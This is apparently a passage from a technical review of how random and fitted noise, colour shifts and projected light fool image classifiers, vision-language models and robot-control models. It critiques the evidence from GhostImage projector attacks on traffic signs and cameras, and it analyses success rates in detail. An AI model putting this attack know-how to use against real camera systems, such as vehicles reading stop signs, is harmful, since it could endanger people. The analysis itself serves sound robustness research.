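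The drop in multiple-choice accuracy understates how much the noise interferes with the models' use of the picture, because the models answered about 42% of the questions correctly without any picture. Gemma 3's accuracy falls by 44.1 points when the picture is missing, so the 12.9 points it loses to noise are 29% of what the picture contributes. The net loss also undercounts new errors, because noise turns a few wrong answers into right ones.

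Saxena and colleagues drew the noise once for each picture, with a fixed random seed. A fixed seed makes the sample repeatable, but it does not support their claim that the results reflect the models and not sampling variation. Each of the 869 questions accounts for 0.12 percentage points, so the small gain at σ = 0.02 could disappear with another draw.

Other results also suggest moderate losses on questions about pictures. *Response Wide Shut?*, a 2025 study of basic visual abilities, describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage but more affected by some, including noise. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), noise at severity 5 lowers the score of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, from 61.9 to 57.4 on a set of questions about photographs.

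Robots that act on camera images can be much more fragile. *StableVLA* (2026) reports these success rates for robot control in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks.

| Tasks | No noise | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 96.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% | 83.0% |
| Goal | 97.2% | 90.6% | 67.8% | 41.8% |
| Spatial | 72.2% | 71.4% | 50.6% | 9.4% |
| Long | 93.2% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 3.4% |

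*Share of tasks completed under Gaussian noise.*

Performance drops most on the long tasks. A robot makes many decisions during a task and one bad decision can spoil it, so a small chance of error at each step could produce losses like these. The figures don't separate this effect from the effects of other differences between the tasks.

### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier still gives the right label y when we add a random perturbation to one picture x:

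PR(x) = P(C(x + δ) = y)

PR(x) depends on the distribution of δ. An attacker who fits noise looks for a distribution that makes PR(x) as low as possible, so we can compare fitted and unfitted noise by their PR(x).

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often random noise causes errors in 229 trained models. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10 with noise drawn uniformly between −γ and γ. The network had ordinary training and classifies 94.85% of clean test pictures correctly, and the averages include only those pictures.

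| γ | Standard deviation | Average probability of a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.017 | 97.6% |
| 0.08 | 0.046 | 76.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.058 | 61.7% |
| 0.12 | 0.069 | 47.1% |

Gaussian noise with γ = 0.08 gave 61.9%, almost the same as uniform noise with γ = 0.10. If Zhang and colleagues set σ = γ for the Gaussian noise and clipped it at ±γ, both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of about 0.058. That would mean the strength of the noise matters much more here than the shape of its distribution.

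At about this strength, the CIFAR-10 network lost 38% of its correct answers, while none of the nine vision-language models lost more than 7.3 points. The tasks and training differ, but picture size probably matters too. An object in a 32 × 32 picture covers few pixels, so a network can average out less of the noise. Error rates measured on CIFAR-10 therefore shouldn't be used to estimate those of a camera system with large pictures.

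Random noise is far from the worst case for the same network. With γ = 0.03, the network keeps an average of 97.6% of its correct answers under random noise. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0% against attacks that set every pixel, presumably with the same limit.

### What repeated draws add

An average error rate of 2.4% doesn't tell an attacker what happens on any one picture. If a picture has a probability p of an error on each independent draw, the probability of at least one error in k draws is

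1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, 100 draws succeed at least once 63% of the time, and 300 draws 95% of the time.

The average error probability in the CIFAR-10 test at γ = 0.03 is 2.36%. If every picture had this error probability, 91% of the pictures would fail at least once in 100 draws. If instead the same 2.36% of pictures failed on every draw, the share that failed at least once would stay at 2.36% regardless of the number of draws.

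Zhang and colleagues' results lie between these extremes. They also report the share of pictures whose error probability stays below each of several thresholds, which means that 10.2% of the pictures have an error probability above 1%, and 5.0% have one above 10%. That 5% must account for at least 47% of all the errors, because the other pictures' error probabilities are too low to produce more than 53%. After 100 draws of noise, between 9% and 67% of the pictures would have failed at least once. The range is wide because the remaining 90% of pictures could have error probabilities anywhere from zero to almost 1%.

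It takes many draws to tell these cases apart. If a researcher tries 100 draws on a picture and sees no error, the true probability of an error could still be as high as 3% per draw. At that rate, another 100 draws would cause at least one error 95% of the time. Most noise benchmarks use far fewer draws per picture, so we can learn little from them about an attacker who can try thousands.

Such an attacker is plausible because a camera takes many pictures a second, each with different grain. In the panda example from Ford and colleagues, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". An attacker would have an even chance of getting that label after 693 draws, or 23 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. This assumes that the scene stays still and that one wrong frame is enough. If the system instead acts on the majority label over many frames, more draws make a rare error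 less likely to determine the result. An attacker then needs noise that succeeds on most draws, which is the strongest reason to fit the noise.

### Random noise on adversarial pictures

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, measured how often an image's predicted label stays the same across repeated draws of random noise. They took 25 ImageNet photographs that the network OverFeat classified correctly and made five adversarial versions of each, all with different target labels. They then added Gaussian noise to the originals and the adversarial versions, using 100 draws for each image at each noise level. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the adversarial perturbation's pixel values. They did the same with 125 handwritten digits and two digit classifiers.

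The original pictures kept their labels much more reliably than the adversarial ones. But the adversarial labels were fairly stable too, especially on ImageNet, and only noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation removed them completely. With the ImageNet network, in almost every case, the 100 draws either all kept the label or all changed it. For many of the digits, some draws kept the label and others changed it.

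The geometry of random noise can explain this difference. Suppose the adversarial perturbation has length D and the noise has the same variance, so that it is about as long. The part of the noise that points towards or away from the decision boundary then has a standard deviation of about D/√d, where d is the number of values in the picture. OverFeat's pictures have 146,523 values, which makes this D/383. If the adversarial perturbation overshoots a flat boundary by 1% of its length, the picture is 3.8 standard deviations past the boundary, and fewer than one draw of noise in 10,000 brings the picture back. The digits have 784 values, so the same overshoot is 0.28 standard deviations, and 39% of draws bring the picture back.

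Repeated draws would therefore have helped an attacker little on most of the ImageNet pictures, although 100 draws are too few to detect error probabilities far below 1%. The noise was also weak in absolute terms. The adversarial perturbations for OverFeat had a standard deviation of about 1.9 steps out of 255, so even the strongest noise had a standard deviation of only about 11 steps (σ = 0.04).

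The experiment also suggests that random noise alone does not necessarily undo an attack. If an attacker moves a large image slightly past the decision boundary, the classifier still mislabels it for nearly every noise sample, even when the noise vector is as long as the attacker's shift.

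## Why choosing the channel means makes the noise effective

Zero-mean noise is as likely to move a picture away from the decision boundary as towards it. An attacker who also chooses the channel means can push every draw in the same direction. This push can only combine uniform changes in red, green and blue, so it is effective only if the classifier reacts to at least one of them.

### The best perturbation in a random subspace

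Fawzi and colleagues analysed attackers with this kind of partial control. The attacker is given m random patterns, each with d values, and may add them to the picture in any proportions. The patterns span a random m-dimensional subspace of image space, and the attacker looks for the shortest perturbation in it that changes the label. They call this the semi-random setting because chance determines the subspace and the attacker then chooses the perturbation within it. The attacker can set every value when m = d, but can only strengthen, weaken or reverse one random pattern when m = 1.

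For a linear classifier, the best perturbation in the subspace has a length of about

√(d/m) · D

where D is again the distance to the nearest decision boundary. On average, a random m-dimensional subspace contains a share m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, including the vector g of the classifier's slopes. The attacker can use only that part of g. Its length is about √(m/d) times that of the whole vector, so the perturbation has to be longer by the inverse of that factor.

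The √d result for purely random noise is the case m = 1. Because of the square root, an attacker who controls just 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the worst-case one, however large the picture is. In one example, Fawzi and colleagues changed a network's label for a photograph from "cauliflower" to "artichoke". The random noise that did this was clearly visible, but the best perturbation in a random ten-dimensional subspace was much harder to see.

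Researchers tested the formula on four networks, with 1,000 pictures for each. For every picture, they searched for the shortest perturbation in the whole space and the shortest one in a random subspace. They then divided the ratio of the second length to the first by √(d/m), so a value of 1 means the formula is exactly right.

| Network | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
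| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

*Measured length divided by the predicted length, averaged over pictures. The last column includes the standard deviation between pictures.*

The averages are close to 1. The search may have missed the shortest perturbation in some cases, but any such error would affect both lengths and partly cancel in their ratio. The large standard deviation for the digits doesn't indicate curved boundaries, because with 784 values, m/d = 1/100 leaves only about eight dimensions, and even a perfectly flat boundary would then give a standard deviation of about 0.33.

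An attacker who chooses three channel means has m = 3, so the factor for a 32 × 32 picture is √(3,072/3) = 32, compared with 55 for a single random direction. The same formula applies to the grids of coloured blocks in *GhostImage*. For N × N blocks, the factor is 32/N, which is 16 for a 2 × 2 grid, 8 for a 4 × 4 grid, and 1 when every pixel has its own mean.

### Why the factor of 32 is only a guide

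The theorem's bounds are loose when m is small. For a linear classifier with ten classes and m = 3, they place the length between about 12 and 250 times D with a probability of at least 80%. For a single flat boundary, calculating the distribution directly gives a narrower range. The median length over random three-dimensional subspaces is 36 times D, and the middle 90% of lengths are between 20 and 93 times D. The experiments don't cover this case, because the smallest subspaces in the CIFAR-10 test had about 31 dimensions.

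Curved boundaries are less of a problem with three dimensions than with one. For two classes, the theorem's condition for nonlinear classifiers requires a radius of curvature of at least about 100,000 times D when m = 3, compared with 17 million times D when m = 1. No one has shown that real networks come close to meeting even the weaker requirement.

A more serious problem is that tints are not random directions. A tint changes every pixel of a channel by the same amount, whereas a random pattern looks like static. Fawzi and colleagues tried one non-random subspace, built from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in many sizes and positions, and a combination too faint to see changed a picture's label to "pineapple". They suggest that the formula still holds approximately if the subspace has statistics close to those of a random one, but uniform colour hardly meets that condition.

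How well a tint works depends on its alignment with the classifier's most sensitive direction, which is the cosine of the angle between them. A typical random direction has an alignment of about 0.018. For a uniform green shift in a 32 × 32 picture, the size of the alignment is

|sum of the slopes in the green channel| / (32 · ‖g‖₂)

If a network only compares neighbouring pixels, as an edge detector does, positive and negative slopes cancel in this sum. The alignment is then zero, and no green tint can change the label. If the network uses the average amount of green, the slopes mostly have the same sign and add up. If it uses nothing else, the alignment is 1, and the green tint is itself the worst-case perturbation. The factor for a tint can therefore range from 1 to infinity. An attacker with white-box access can compute the alignment for a given picture with one backward pass.

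The best tint combines the three channels in proportion to their alignments. If these are 0.03 for red, 0.1 for green and −0.05 for blue, the best tint adds a little red and a lot of green, and removes some blue. Its alignment is √(0.03² + 0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.116. A projector can't remove blue light, so an attacker using one would leave blue unchanged and get an alignment of 0.104. If the alignment is negative in all three channels, adding light moves the picture away from this boundary, and the attacker has to look for another boundary.

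### The error probability with a tint

For a linear classifier, we can extend the half-space formula to noise with a tint. Let the shift be the distance that the channel means move the picture towards the decision boundary. For a green mean of μ in a 32 × 32 picture, the tint has a length of 32μ, so

shift = 32 · μ · alignment

If σ is the same in all channels, the grain adds a Gaussian movement towards or away from the boundary, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The total movement is Gaussian with mean equal to the shift, and the classifier errs if this movement exceeds D:

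P(error) = Φ((shift − D)/σ)

When σ differs between channels, we must use an average σ in the formula. To compute it, we weight each channel's σ² by the channel's share of the squared slopes, add the three results and take the square root.

In the earlier example, where D = 0.23 and σ = 0.1, zero-mean noise causes an error on 1% of draws. The next table shows the same example with a green tint added.

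| Green mean | Alignment 0.018 | Alignment 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 13% | more than 99.9% |

*Error probability for a linear classifier with D = 0.23 and σ = 0.1.*

At an alignment of 0.1, a tint with a green mean of 0.05 raises the error rate from 1% to 24%, but increases the root-mean-square length of the noise only from 5.5 to 5.8. To reach the same error rate without a tint, the attacker would have to more than triple σ, which would increase the length to about 18. With a single flat boundary, zero-mean noise of any strength can't raise the error rate above 50%, so it can't reach the 82% in the third row.

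The advantage nearly disappears at an alignment of 0.018. A green mean of 0.1 then shifts the picture by only 0.058, and the error rate rises to 4%. The result is the same for pictures of any size, because a larger picture increases the tint's length and reduces the typical alignment by the same factor. Choosing the means is therefore effective only if classifiers respond more to uniform colour than to a random pattern, which experiments must test.

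### When grain helps the attacker and when it hurts

The formula also shows how the effect of grain depends on the tint. If the shift is smaller than D, the tint alone doesn't change the label, and errors occur only when the grain adds enough to the shift to make up the difference. More grain makes this more likely. If the shift is larger than D, the tint changes the label by itself, and the grain can only change it back.

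| σ | Green mean 0.05 (shift 0.16) | Green mean 0.1 (shift 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 67% |

*Error probability with D = 0.23 and an alignment of 0.1.*

The claim by Man and colleagues that steadier equipment brings more success is therefore true of the stronger tint in this example and false of the weaker one. An attacker may have only a weak tint because the surroundings are bright, the projector is too weak, or no available colour has a good alignment. Grain is useful to such an attacker if a single wrong frame is enough. The weaker tint causes no errors without grain, but with grain at σ = 0.1 it causes an error in about one frame in four.

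The claim is correct for an attacker who can make the tint as strong as necessary. For the attack to succeed on 95% of draws, the shift must exceed D by 1.64σ. With σ = 0.1, this requires a green mean of 0.12, while a mean just above 0.07 is enough without grain. Steadier equipment therefore lets the attacker use less light for the same success rate, or get a higher success rate with the same light.

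A fit that stops when the expected logits are equal fails on half of the draws. In a linear classifier, this happens when the shift equals D, and the failure rate there is the same for any σ. A targeted attack may succeed on fewer than half of the draws, because a third class can sometimes have the highest logit.

The confidence margin κ has to grow in proportion to the grain, because the gap between the two logits varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of ‖g‖₂ · σ. A margin that works for one projector may therefore be too small for a projector with more grain.

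All of this assumes that the slopes stay the same as the tint moves the picture. A green mean of 0.1 moves it a distance of 3.2, about 14 times the D in the example, and a deep network's slopes can change a lot over that distance.

### How classifiers respond to a change of colour

Experiments on colour often rotate the hue of every pixel by the same angle around the colour wheel, so that reds might become greens and greens become blues. Most don't tint the image by adding a constant to each channel. Rotation leaves a grey pixel unchanged, whereas a tint shows most clearly on grey. Rotation tests show whether a network relies on colour, but they are less informative about how strong a tint must be to be effective.

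Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers by shifting the hue of every pixel in a picture by one amount and the saturation by another. They left each pixel's brightness, defined as the largest of its three channel values, unchanged. For each picture, they tried up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts, starting with small changes in saturation, and stopped at the first error. VGG16's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. People could still recognise the objects in the paper's examples.

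The first attempt on each picture was a random hue shift with no change in saturation, and it fooled the network on more than 14% of pictures. This rate involves no search, so the search accounts for most of the damage. A targeted version succeeded in 35.4% of cases, so the attacker could reach about three of the nine wrong labels for the average picture. That is high for two parameters, and it suggests that three channel means may be enough for some targets but not for most.

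The same attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 8.4%. That network was among the best at resisting small changes to individual pixels, but its resistance didn't extend to changes in colour.

More recent networks still depend on colour. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) rotated the hue of ImageNet photographs to ten evenly spaced positions, including the original. The table shows their results for three versions of ResNet-34, a medium-sized network.

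| Training | Original photographs | Average over ten hues | No colour (greyscale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 50.6% | 49.5% |

Training on Gaussian noise barely changed the drop in accuracy caused by wrong colours, which fits the view that networks are vulnerable to grain and tint for different reasons. Adversarial training made the drop larger. Kihara and colleagues suggest that this training discourages a network from using fine texture and may lead it to rely more on colour. With a longer and more modern training recipe, the ordinary network reached 75.9% accuracy on the original photographs but averaged only 64.0% on the nine rotated versions.

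On average, wrong colours reduce the ordinary network's accuracy about as much as removing colour does. These averages cover fixed hue angles, however, whereas an attacker would choose the worst angle for each picture. Kihara and colleagues also marked many channels in the network's early layers, starting with the first, whose response changed with the hue. This suggests that the network doesn't discard colour early on, but the evidence is rough because they selected the channels by eye.

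A network can also come to depend on the colours in its training data. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, trained a ResNet on computer-generated pictures of simple objects. It made no errors on new pictures with familiar colours, but shifting the hue of the whole picture raised its error rate to 51%. Networks with the structure of hue built into their design made almost no errors in the same test. The pictures are much simpler than photographs, so the size of the effect won't carry over to them, but the ordinary network hadn't learned to ignore colour on its own.

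The colour errors that cameras make by themselves do much less harm. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) tested two small networks on photographs with the wrong white balance, which gives the whole picture a colour cast. Accuracy was about 6% lower than with the camera's correct setting. A wrong white balance is closer to a tint than a hue rotation is, and nobody had chosen these casts to fool a classifier. A tint of ordinary strength that isn't chosen to fool the classifier therefore probably lowers accuracy only slightly.

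Vision-language models vary widely in how well they handle recoloured pictures. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 493 pictures with questions whose answers don't depend on colour, and nine recoloured versions of each. Three versions changed the hue of the whole picture, and the other six changed only one part. A model passed a picture if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. InternVL2.5-78B had the highest pass rate of the 32 models tested, at 86.2%. GPT-4o passed 46.2% of the pictures, or 69.9% when asked to reason step by step. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The failure rate overstates how often recolouring caused the errors, because it includes pictures that a model already got wrong in the original colours.

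### Attacks that search for a harmful colour

Colour-based attacks have become a separate research area. *TaFD* (2026) traces them to Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation shifts and notes that they produce large ℓp distances but still resemble realistic changes in a photograph. The attacks differ mainly in how much the colour change may vary across the image.

*ColorFool* (2019) recolours separate regions of an image without changing their lightness. It works in the Lab colour space, which has one coordinate for lightness and two for colour, and it preserves the colours of regions where viewers would easily notice a change, such as those showing a person. According to *Back in Black* (2021), it picks the colour shifts at random from ranges that look natural. *ColorFool* therefore chooses its tint at random, whereas per-channel noise has a fixed tint and random grain.

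ReColorAdv, an attack by Laidlaw and Feizi, applies one function to the colour of every pixel. They ran it on red, green and blue values, and also in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people see. The simplest such function adds the same amount to every value in a channel, which shifts the channel's mean.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) presents cAdv, an attack that recolours photographs to make a network assign them a chosen class, and often succeeds. In one version, the new colours were strongly related to the target class, as when the attack made a network label a car as a tench, a kind of fish. Pictures with larger colour changes fooled other networks more often and were more likely to survive defences. This suggests that different networks learn some of the same associations between colours and classes, which would help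 an attacker who doesn't know the classifier's weights.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tests an attack on CLIP that is closer to per-channel noise. The attack adjusts one curve for each colour channel, which determines how every value in that channel changes, wherever it is in the picture. It lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 2.2%. The attack adds no grain, and blurring the picture doesn't remove its effect. But each curve has many adjustable pieces, presumably 64, while a channel mean can only raise or lower the whole curve, so three channel means will do less damage.

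An attack on robots has six parameters, the same number as per-channel noise. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) shone a simulated spotlight on a robot's workspace and adjusted the light's hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam width. They had no access to the weights of the robot's control model, so they searched by trial and error for settings that would make the robot fail. They used the same fitted settings for every task in a collection.

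| Tasks | No spotlight | Random spotlight | Fitted spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Long | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |

*Share of tasks completed by SmolVLA, a robot-control model.*

Choosing six numbers was enough to stop the robot completely, and a single setting worked for a whole collection of tasks. But Watanabe and colleagues fitted the light on the same tasks they used for the test, so the robot's success rate may be somewhat above zero on new tasks. Random spotlights already caused most of the failures, so fitting could add less than in the CIFAR-10 attack. The spotlight also changed brightness and shadows, so colour was only part of the cause.

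### Whether "random noise" is the right name

When the green mean is 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the fixed tint fools the classifier, even though random grain makes up three quarters of the noise's expected squared length and would be obvious to anyone looking at the picture. In the linear example with an alignment of 0.1, removing the tint would reduce the error rate from 82% to 1%, while removing the grain would raise it to 100%.

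When the channel means are enough to move the image across the decision boundary, "a fitted tint with noise on top" describes the perturbation more accurately than "noise". The word "noise" fits the attacker's situation better than the mechanism. For an attacker who can't set individual pixels, the grain is mostly an obstacle. The name is fully accurate only when the tint falls short of the boundary and the grain moves the image the rest of the way.

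Calling fitted noise "random" can mislead readers about what a success rate means. If fitted noise fools a classifier on 80% of draws and zero-mean noise with the same σ fools it on 1%, the results don't show that the classifier is fragile to random noise. Two further controls would separate the possible causes. Applying the fitted tint without grain would show whether the randomness contributes anything. Applying random tints of the same strength would show how much of the success comes from fitting the colour and how much from using any strong tint.

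## Experiments with fitted per-channel noise

Very few experiments test fitted per-channel noise. For the 2019 poster, Man, Li and Gerdes ran one large digital test and two demonstrations with a projector. *GhostImage* reports one result for a single block of colour and many for finer grids. In most later work on disturbed cameras, the attacker either controls more than a noise distribution or doesn't fit the disturbance to a model.

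### The poster's digital test

Man and colleagues attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, a design from Carlini and Wagner. They trained it to 80% accuracy using defensive distillation, in which a network is trained on another network's softened probabilities instead of plain labels.

The experiment covered 100 randomly chosen pictures and all nine wrong labels for each, making 900 separate fits, with 100 draws of noise per estimate. The attack reached its target in 83% of these cases, a high rate for an attack that uses six fitted numbers. Hosseini and Poovendran's targeted attack, which adjusts only hue and saturation, succeeded in 35% of cases on CIFAR-10.

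Man and colleagues report no control with unfitted noise, but its success rate, averaged over a picture's nine targets, couldn't have exceeded 1/9, or 11%. One draw of noise produces one label, which can match at most one target, so this limit holds for any noise that doesn't depend on the target, however strong it is. The same limit applies to a random tint. Fitting therefore made a large difference on this network.

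This limit holds if each case was scored on one draw or on the share of draws that hit the target, but not if one hit in many draws was enough for success. Man and colleagues don't say which rule they used.

A more serious omission is the size of the noise. They printed an example for each pair of classes, but didn't report the fitted means and standard deviations or any norm. The objective did little to keep the noise small, so the 83% could come from mild tints or from noise that nearly hides the object. They also didn't test the tints without grain, so we don't know whether the grain contributed anything.

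The test also used no held-out images, and *GhostImage* does not separately test a shared fit on new images. The attacker's success rate under the poster's threat model is therefore unknown.

Two smaller uncertainties hardly affect the result. If the network misclassified 20 of the 100 pictures before the attack, each already had one of its nine target labels, so about 20 of the 900 cases needed no attack. The sampling error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way if the 900 cases were independent, but with only 100 pictures it could be as large as 7 points if all nine attacks on a picture tended to succeed or fail together.

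### Two demonstrations with a projector

In the first demonstration, Man and colleagues displayed a picture of a ship on a laptop and fitted noise to make the network classify it as a frog. The noise looked mostly green. They shone it at the camera with a projector, and it spread over the ship through lens flare and blooming, in which charge from overexposed parts of the sensor spills into neighbouring parts. The network labelled the resulting photograph a frog. In the second demonstration, they got a "pedestrian crossing" sign classified as "signal ahead".

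The two reported successes come from an unknown number of attempts, so they don't give a success rate. The 11% limit doesn't help here, because it applies to an average over all nine targets. Any strong green light might have made the classifier label the ship a frog, perhaps because frogs often appear among green leaves. A photograph with an unfitted green light of the same strength would have tested this.

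### How the camera path changes the noise

The noise that reaches a classifier differs from the noise an attacker sends. In *GhostImage*, Man and colleagues describe the path from projector to camera with this formula:

y = γ · (ρ · I · H · δ/‖δ‖ + x), with γ = I_env/(I + I_env)

Here x is the undisturbed value of a pixel, δ is the projected colour and y is the recorded value. I is the light that reaches the camera from the projector, and I_env is the light from the surroundings. H is a colour matrix and ρ is a constant, both fitted to measurements.

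The factor γ is the dimming caused by automatic exposure, which affects both the projected light and the scene. In a room with 300 lux, raising the projector's light from 400 to 1,200 lux makes the ghost only 1.4 times as bright, but cuts the object's brightness from 43% to 20% of its original level. With strong light, the attack therefore works more by darkening the object than by adding to it. Per-channel noise as defined in the poster has no such dimming effect.

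The colour matrix in *GhostImage* keeps half of the red and green light and 80% of the blue, and a tenth of the blue leaks into the red channel. White light, (1, 1, 1), arrives as (0.6, 0.5, 0.8), which is bluish. Because of the leak, the recorded red and blue values have a correlation of about 0.2 even if the projected channels vary independently with equal variance.

The pattern also loses detail because it gets coarser with distance and blurs, which the formula leaves out. Man and colleagues tested five grids, from 32 × 32 to 2 × 2 blocks, for distances of one to five metres. Their equation for the ghost's resolution gives about 26 blocks per side at one metre and about 5 at five, in inverse proportion to distance. The results are therefore more reliable for comparing grids than for comparing distances.

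A camera frame usually has many more pixels than the classifier's input, so software shrinks it, which weakens grain more than tint. If the software averages each square of 10 × 10 pixels into one, the standard deviation of independent grain falls from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.01, while the channel means stay the same. Digital tests that add grain directly to a 32 × 32 picture skip this step, so they probably overstate the effect of grain in a real camera.

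### One block of colour on ImageNet

The pure per-channel case appears once in *GhostImage*, in an untargeted attack on the ImageNet network Inception V3. Man and colleagues emulated this attack by computing what the camera would record instead of taking photographs.

| Grid | Channel means to fit | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 80% |
| 3 × 3 or finer | 27 or more | 100% |

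*Emulated attacks on Inception V3.*

The targeted version of this test used ten pictures. If the untargeted version used the same ten, the 50% is five pictures, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

It also isn't clear that fitting caused the 50% success rate. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the rate has no limit like the 11% in the poster's test. Ford and colleagues found that the same network misclassifies about 60% of ImageNet pictures under ordinary Gaussian noise, averaged over five strengths, though this includes its errors on clean pictures. Without a comparison to unfitted noise of equal strength, the 50% is weak evidence that fitting per-channel noise helps. The rise to 100% with finer grids is better evidence that controlling the noise pattern helps.

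For the targeted attacks, Man and colleagues combined the ten pictures with twenty randomly chosen targets. The success rate was close to 100% for grids of 15 × 15 and finer, and fell sharply at 10 × 10 and coarser. They suggest that reaching one particular label out of 1,000 takes more adjustable values than a coarse grid has, and the untargeted results support this.

However, the number of adjustable values can't be the whole explanation, because the poster's attack reached most of its CIFAR-10 targets with only three means and three standard deviations, whereas a 10 × 10 grid has 300 means. With ten classes, each class probably takes up more of the image space than it would with 1,000. The poster's digital noise could also darken a channel, which projected light can't do directly.

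*GhostImage* also reports CIFAR-10 tests, again by emulation only, on a network with the same design and 80% accuracy as the poster's. The grids ranged from 32 × 32 down to 2 × 2, so there is no single-block result to compare with the 83%. Success fell as the grids became coarser but was higher than for traffic signs. Man and colleagues attribute the higher success to the variety within each CIFAR-10 class, which makes the classifier less certain of its labels.

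### Traffic signs, emulated and photographed

Most photographs in *GhostImage* are of traffic signs. The classifier distinguished eight American signs with 96% accuracy. In a creation attack, the projector had to make a blank scene look like a chosen sign. In an alteration attack, it had to make one real sign look like another.

Man and colleagues first tried shrinking a picture of the target sign to the available number of blocks and projecting it. This attack doesn't use the classifier.

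| Grid | Creation, digital | Creation, photographed | Alteration, digital | Alteration, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 16 × 16 | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 8 × 8 | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 × 4 | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 × 2 | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

*Success of unfitted patterns. The digital version simply adds the pattern to the picture.*

The digital results are far too optimistic because they leave out the camera path. The creation results for the coarsest grid are no better than chance. A classifier that always gave the same label would be right for one target in eight, or 12.5%.

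Man and colleagues then fitted the patterns to the classifier, accounting for the camera path. Emulated creation attacks succeeded in every case, even with four blocks. In real photographs, the success rates were slightly lower and fell a little with distance. The paper shows these rates only in a graph, but they are far above the 10% for the unfitted four-block pattern. This is the best evidence from real photographs that fitting a coarse pattern to a classifier works.

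Creation attacks on this classifier are easier than they sound. It has no label for "no sign", so it must assign four patches of colour on a blackboard to one of its eight signs. In a complete system, a detector would first have to pick out the patches as a possible sign, and Man and colleagues assumed that it would.

Alteration attacks did somewhat worse, especially from three metres. The real sign was still visible, and the light didn't line up with it perfectly. The full version of Man and colleagues' paper gives results for all 56 pairs of true sign and target in the emulated attacks with an 8 × 8 grid. The overall success rate was 75%, but the attack always worked for 40 pairs, never worked for 14, and had mixed results for only two. Retrying a failing pair with another picture or another draw of noise would not help an attacker.

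Five of the 14 failing pairs had the "school" sign as their target. Man and colleagues suggest that this sign was harder to target because it has an unusual shape and is green, while the other signs are red or yellow. The camera path may have added to the difficulty by weakening green light more than blue.

They also tried using a sheet of glass to combine the object and the projected pattern, without relying on ghosts. With a 4 × 4 grid, 55% of these photographed alteration attacks succeeded.

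### Outdoor tests and other cameras

For the outdoor test, Man and colleagues put the camera on a car facing a stop sign, with the projector about four metres away.

| Time | Light from the surroundings | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 40,000 lux | 0% |
| Dusk | 4,000 lux | 51% |
| Night | 30 lux | 42.9% |

*Targeted alteration of a real stop sign, photographed outdoors.*

Success again depended mostly on the target. At dusk and at night, every attempt to change the stop sign into "yield", "added lane" or "pedestrian crossing" succeeded. With eight signs, a stop sign has seven possible targets, so the 42.9% success rate at night means that these three targets always worked and the other four never did. At dusk, some attempts at the other four must also have succeeded.

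The rates outdoors were 30% lower than indoors at the same distance. Man and colleagues had not refitted their model of the camera path for outdoor use, and conditions outdoors were less predictable.

The difference between dusk and night is also hard to explain with that model. The projector gave at most 1,200 lux at one metre, which falls to 75 lux at four metres. If the outdoor tests used the same range of projector settings, the projector's light was under 2% of the surrounding light at dusk but more than twice the surrounding light at night, so the attack should have been much stronger at night. One possible reason it wasn't is that the car's headlights were on, which would have made a reflective sign look far brighter than the reading of 30 lux suggests.

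Creation attacks had lower success rates on a second camera with a simpler lens. The rate was 75% at one metre and fell to 46%, 34% and 12.5% as the distance increased to four metres. The last figure is again exactly what a constant label would produce. Man and colleagues had not refitted the camera path for this camera either, and its automatic exposure was not working.

The third test used a home security camera, with Inception V3 as the classifier. They chose six pictures that the network labelled as clothing or sunglasses, because it has no label for a person. For each picture they fitted ten patterns of 3 × 3 blocks, and every pattern changed the label in real photographs. The attack was untargeted, and the experiment had no control. Common wrong labels included "jellyfish", "geyser" and "table lamp", which suggests that the network may have reacted to a bright haze that almost any light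 would cause.

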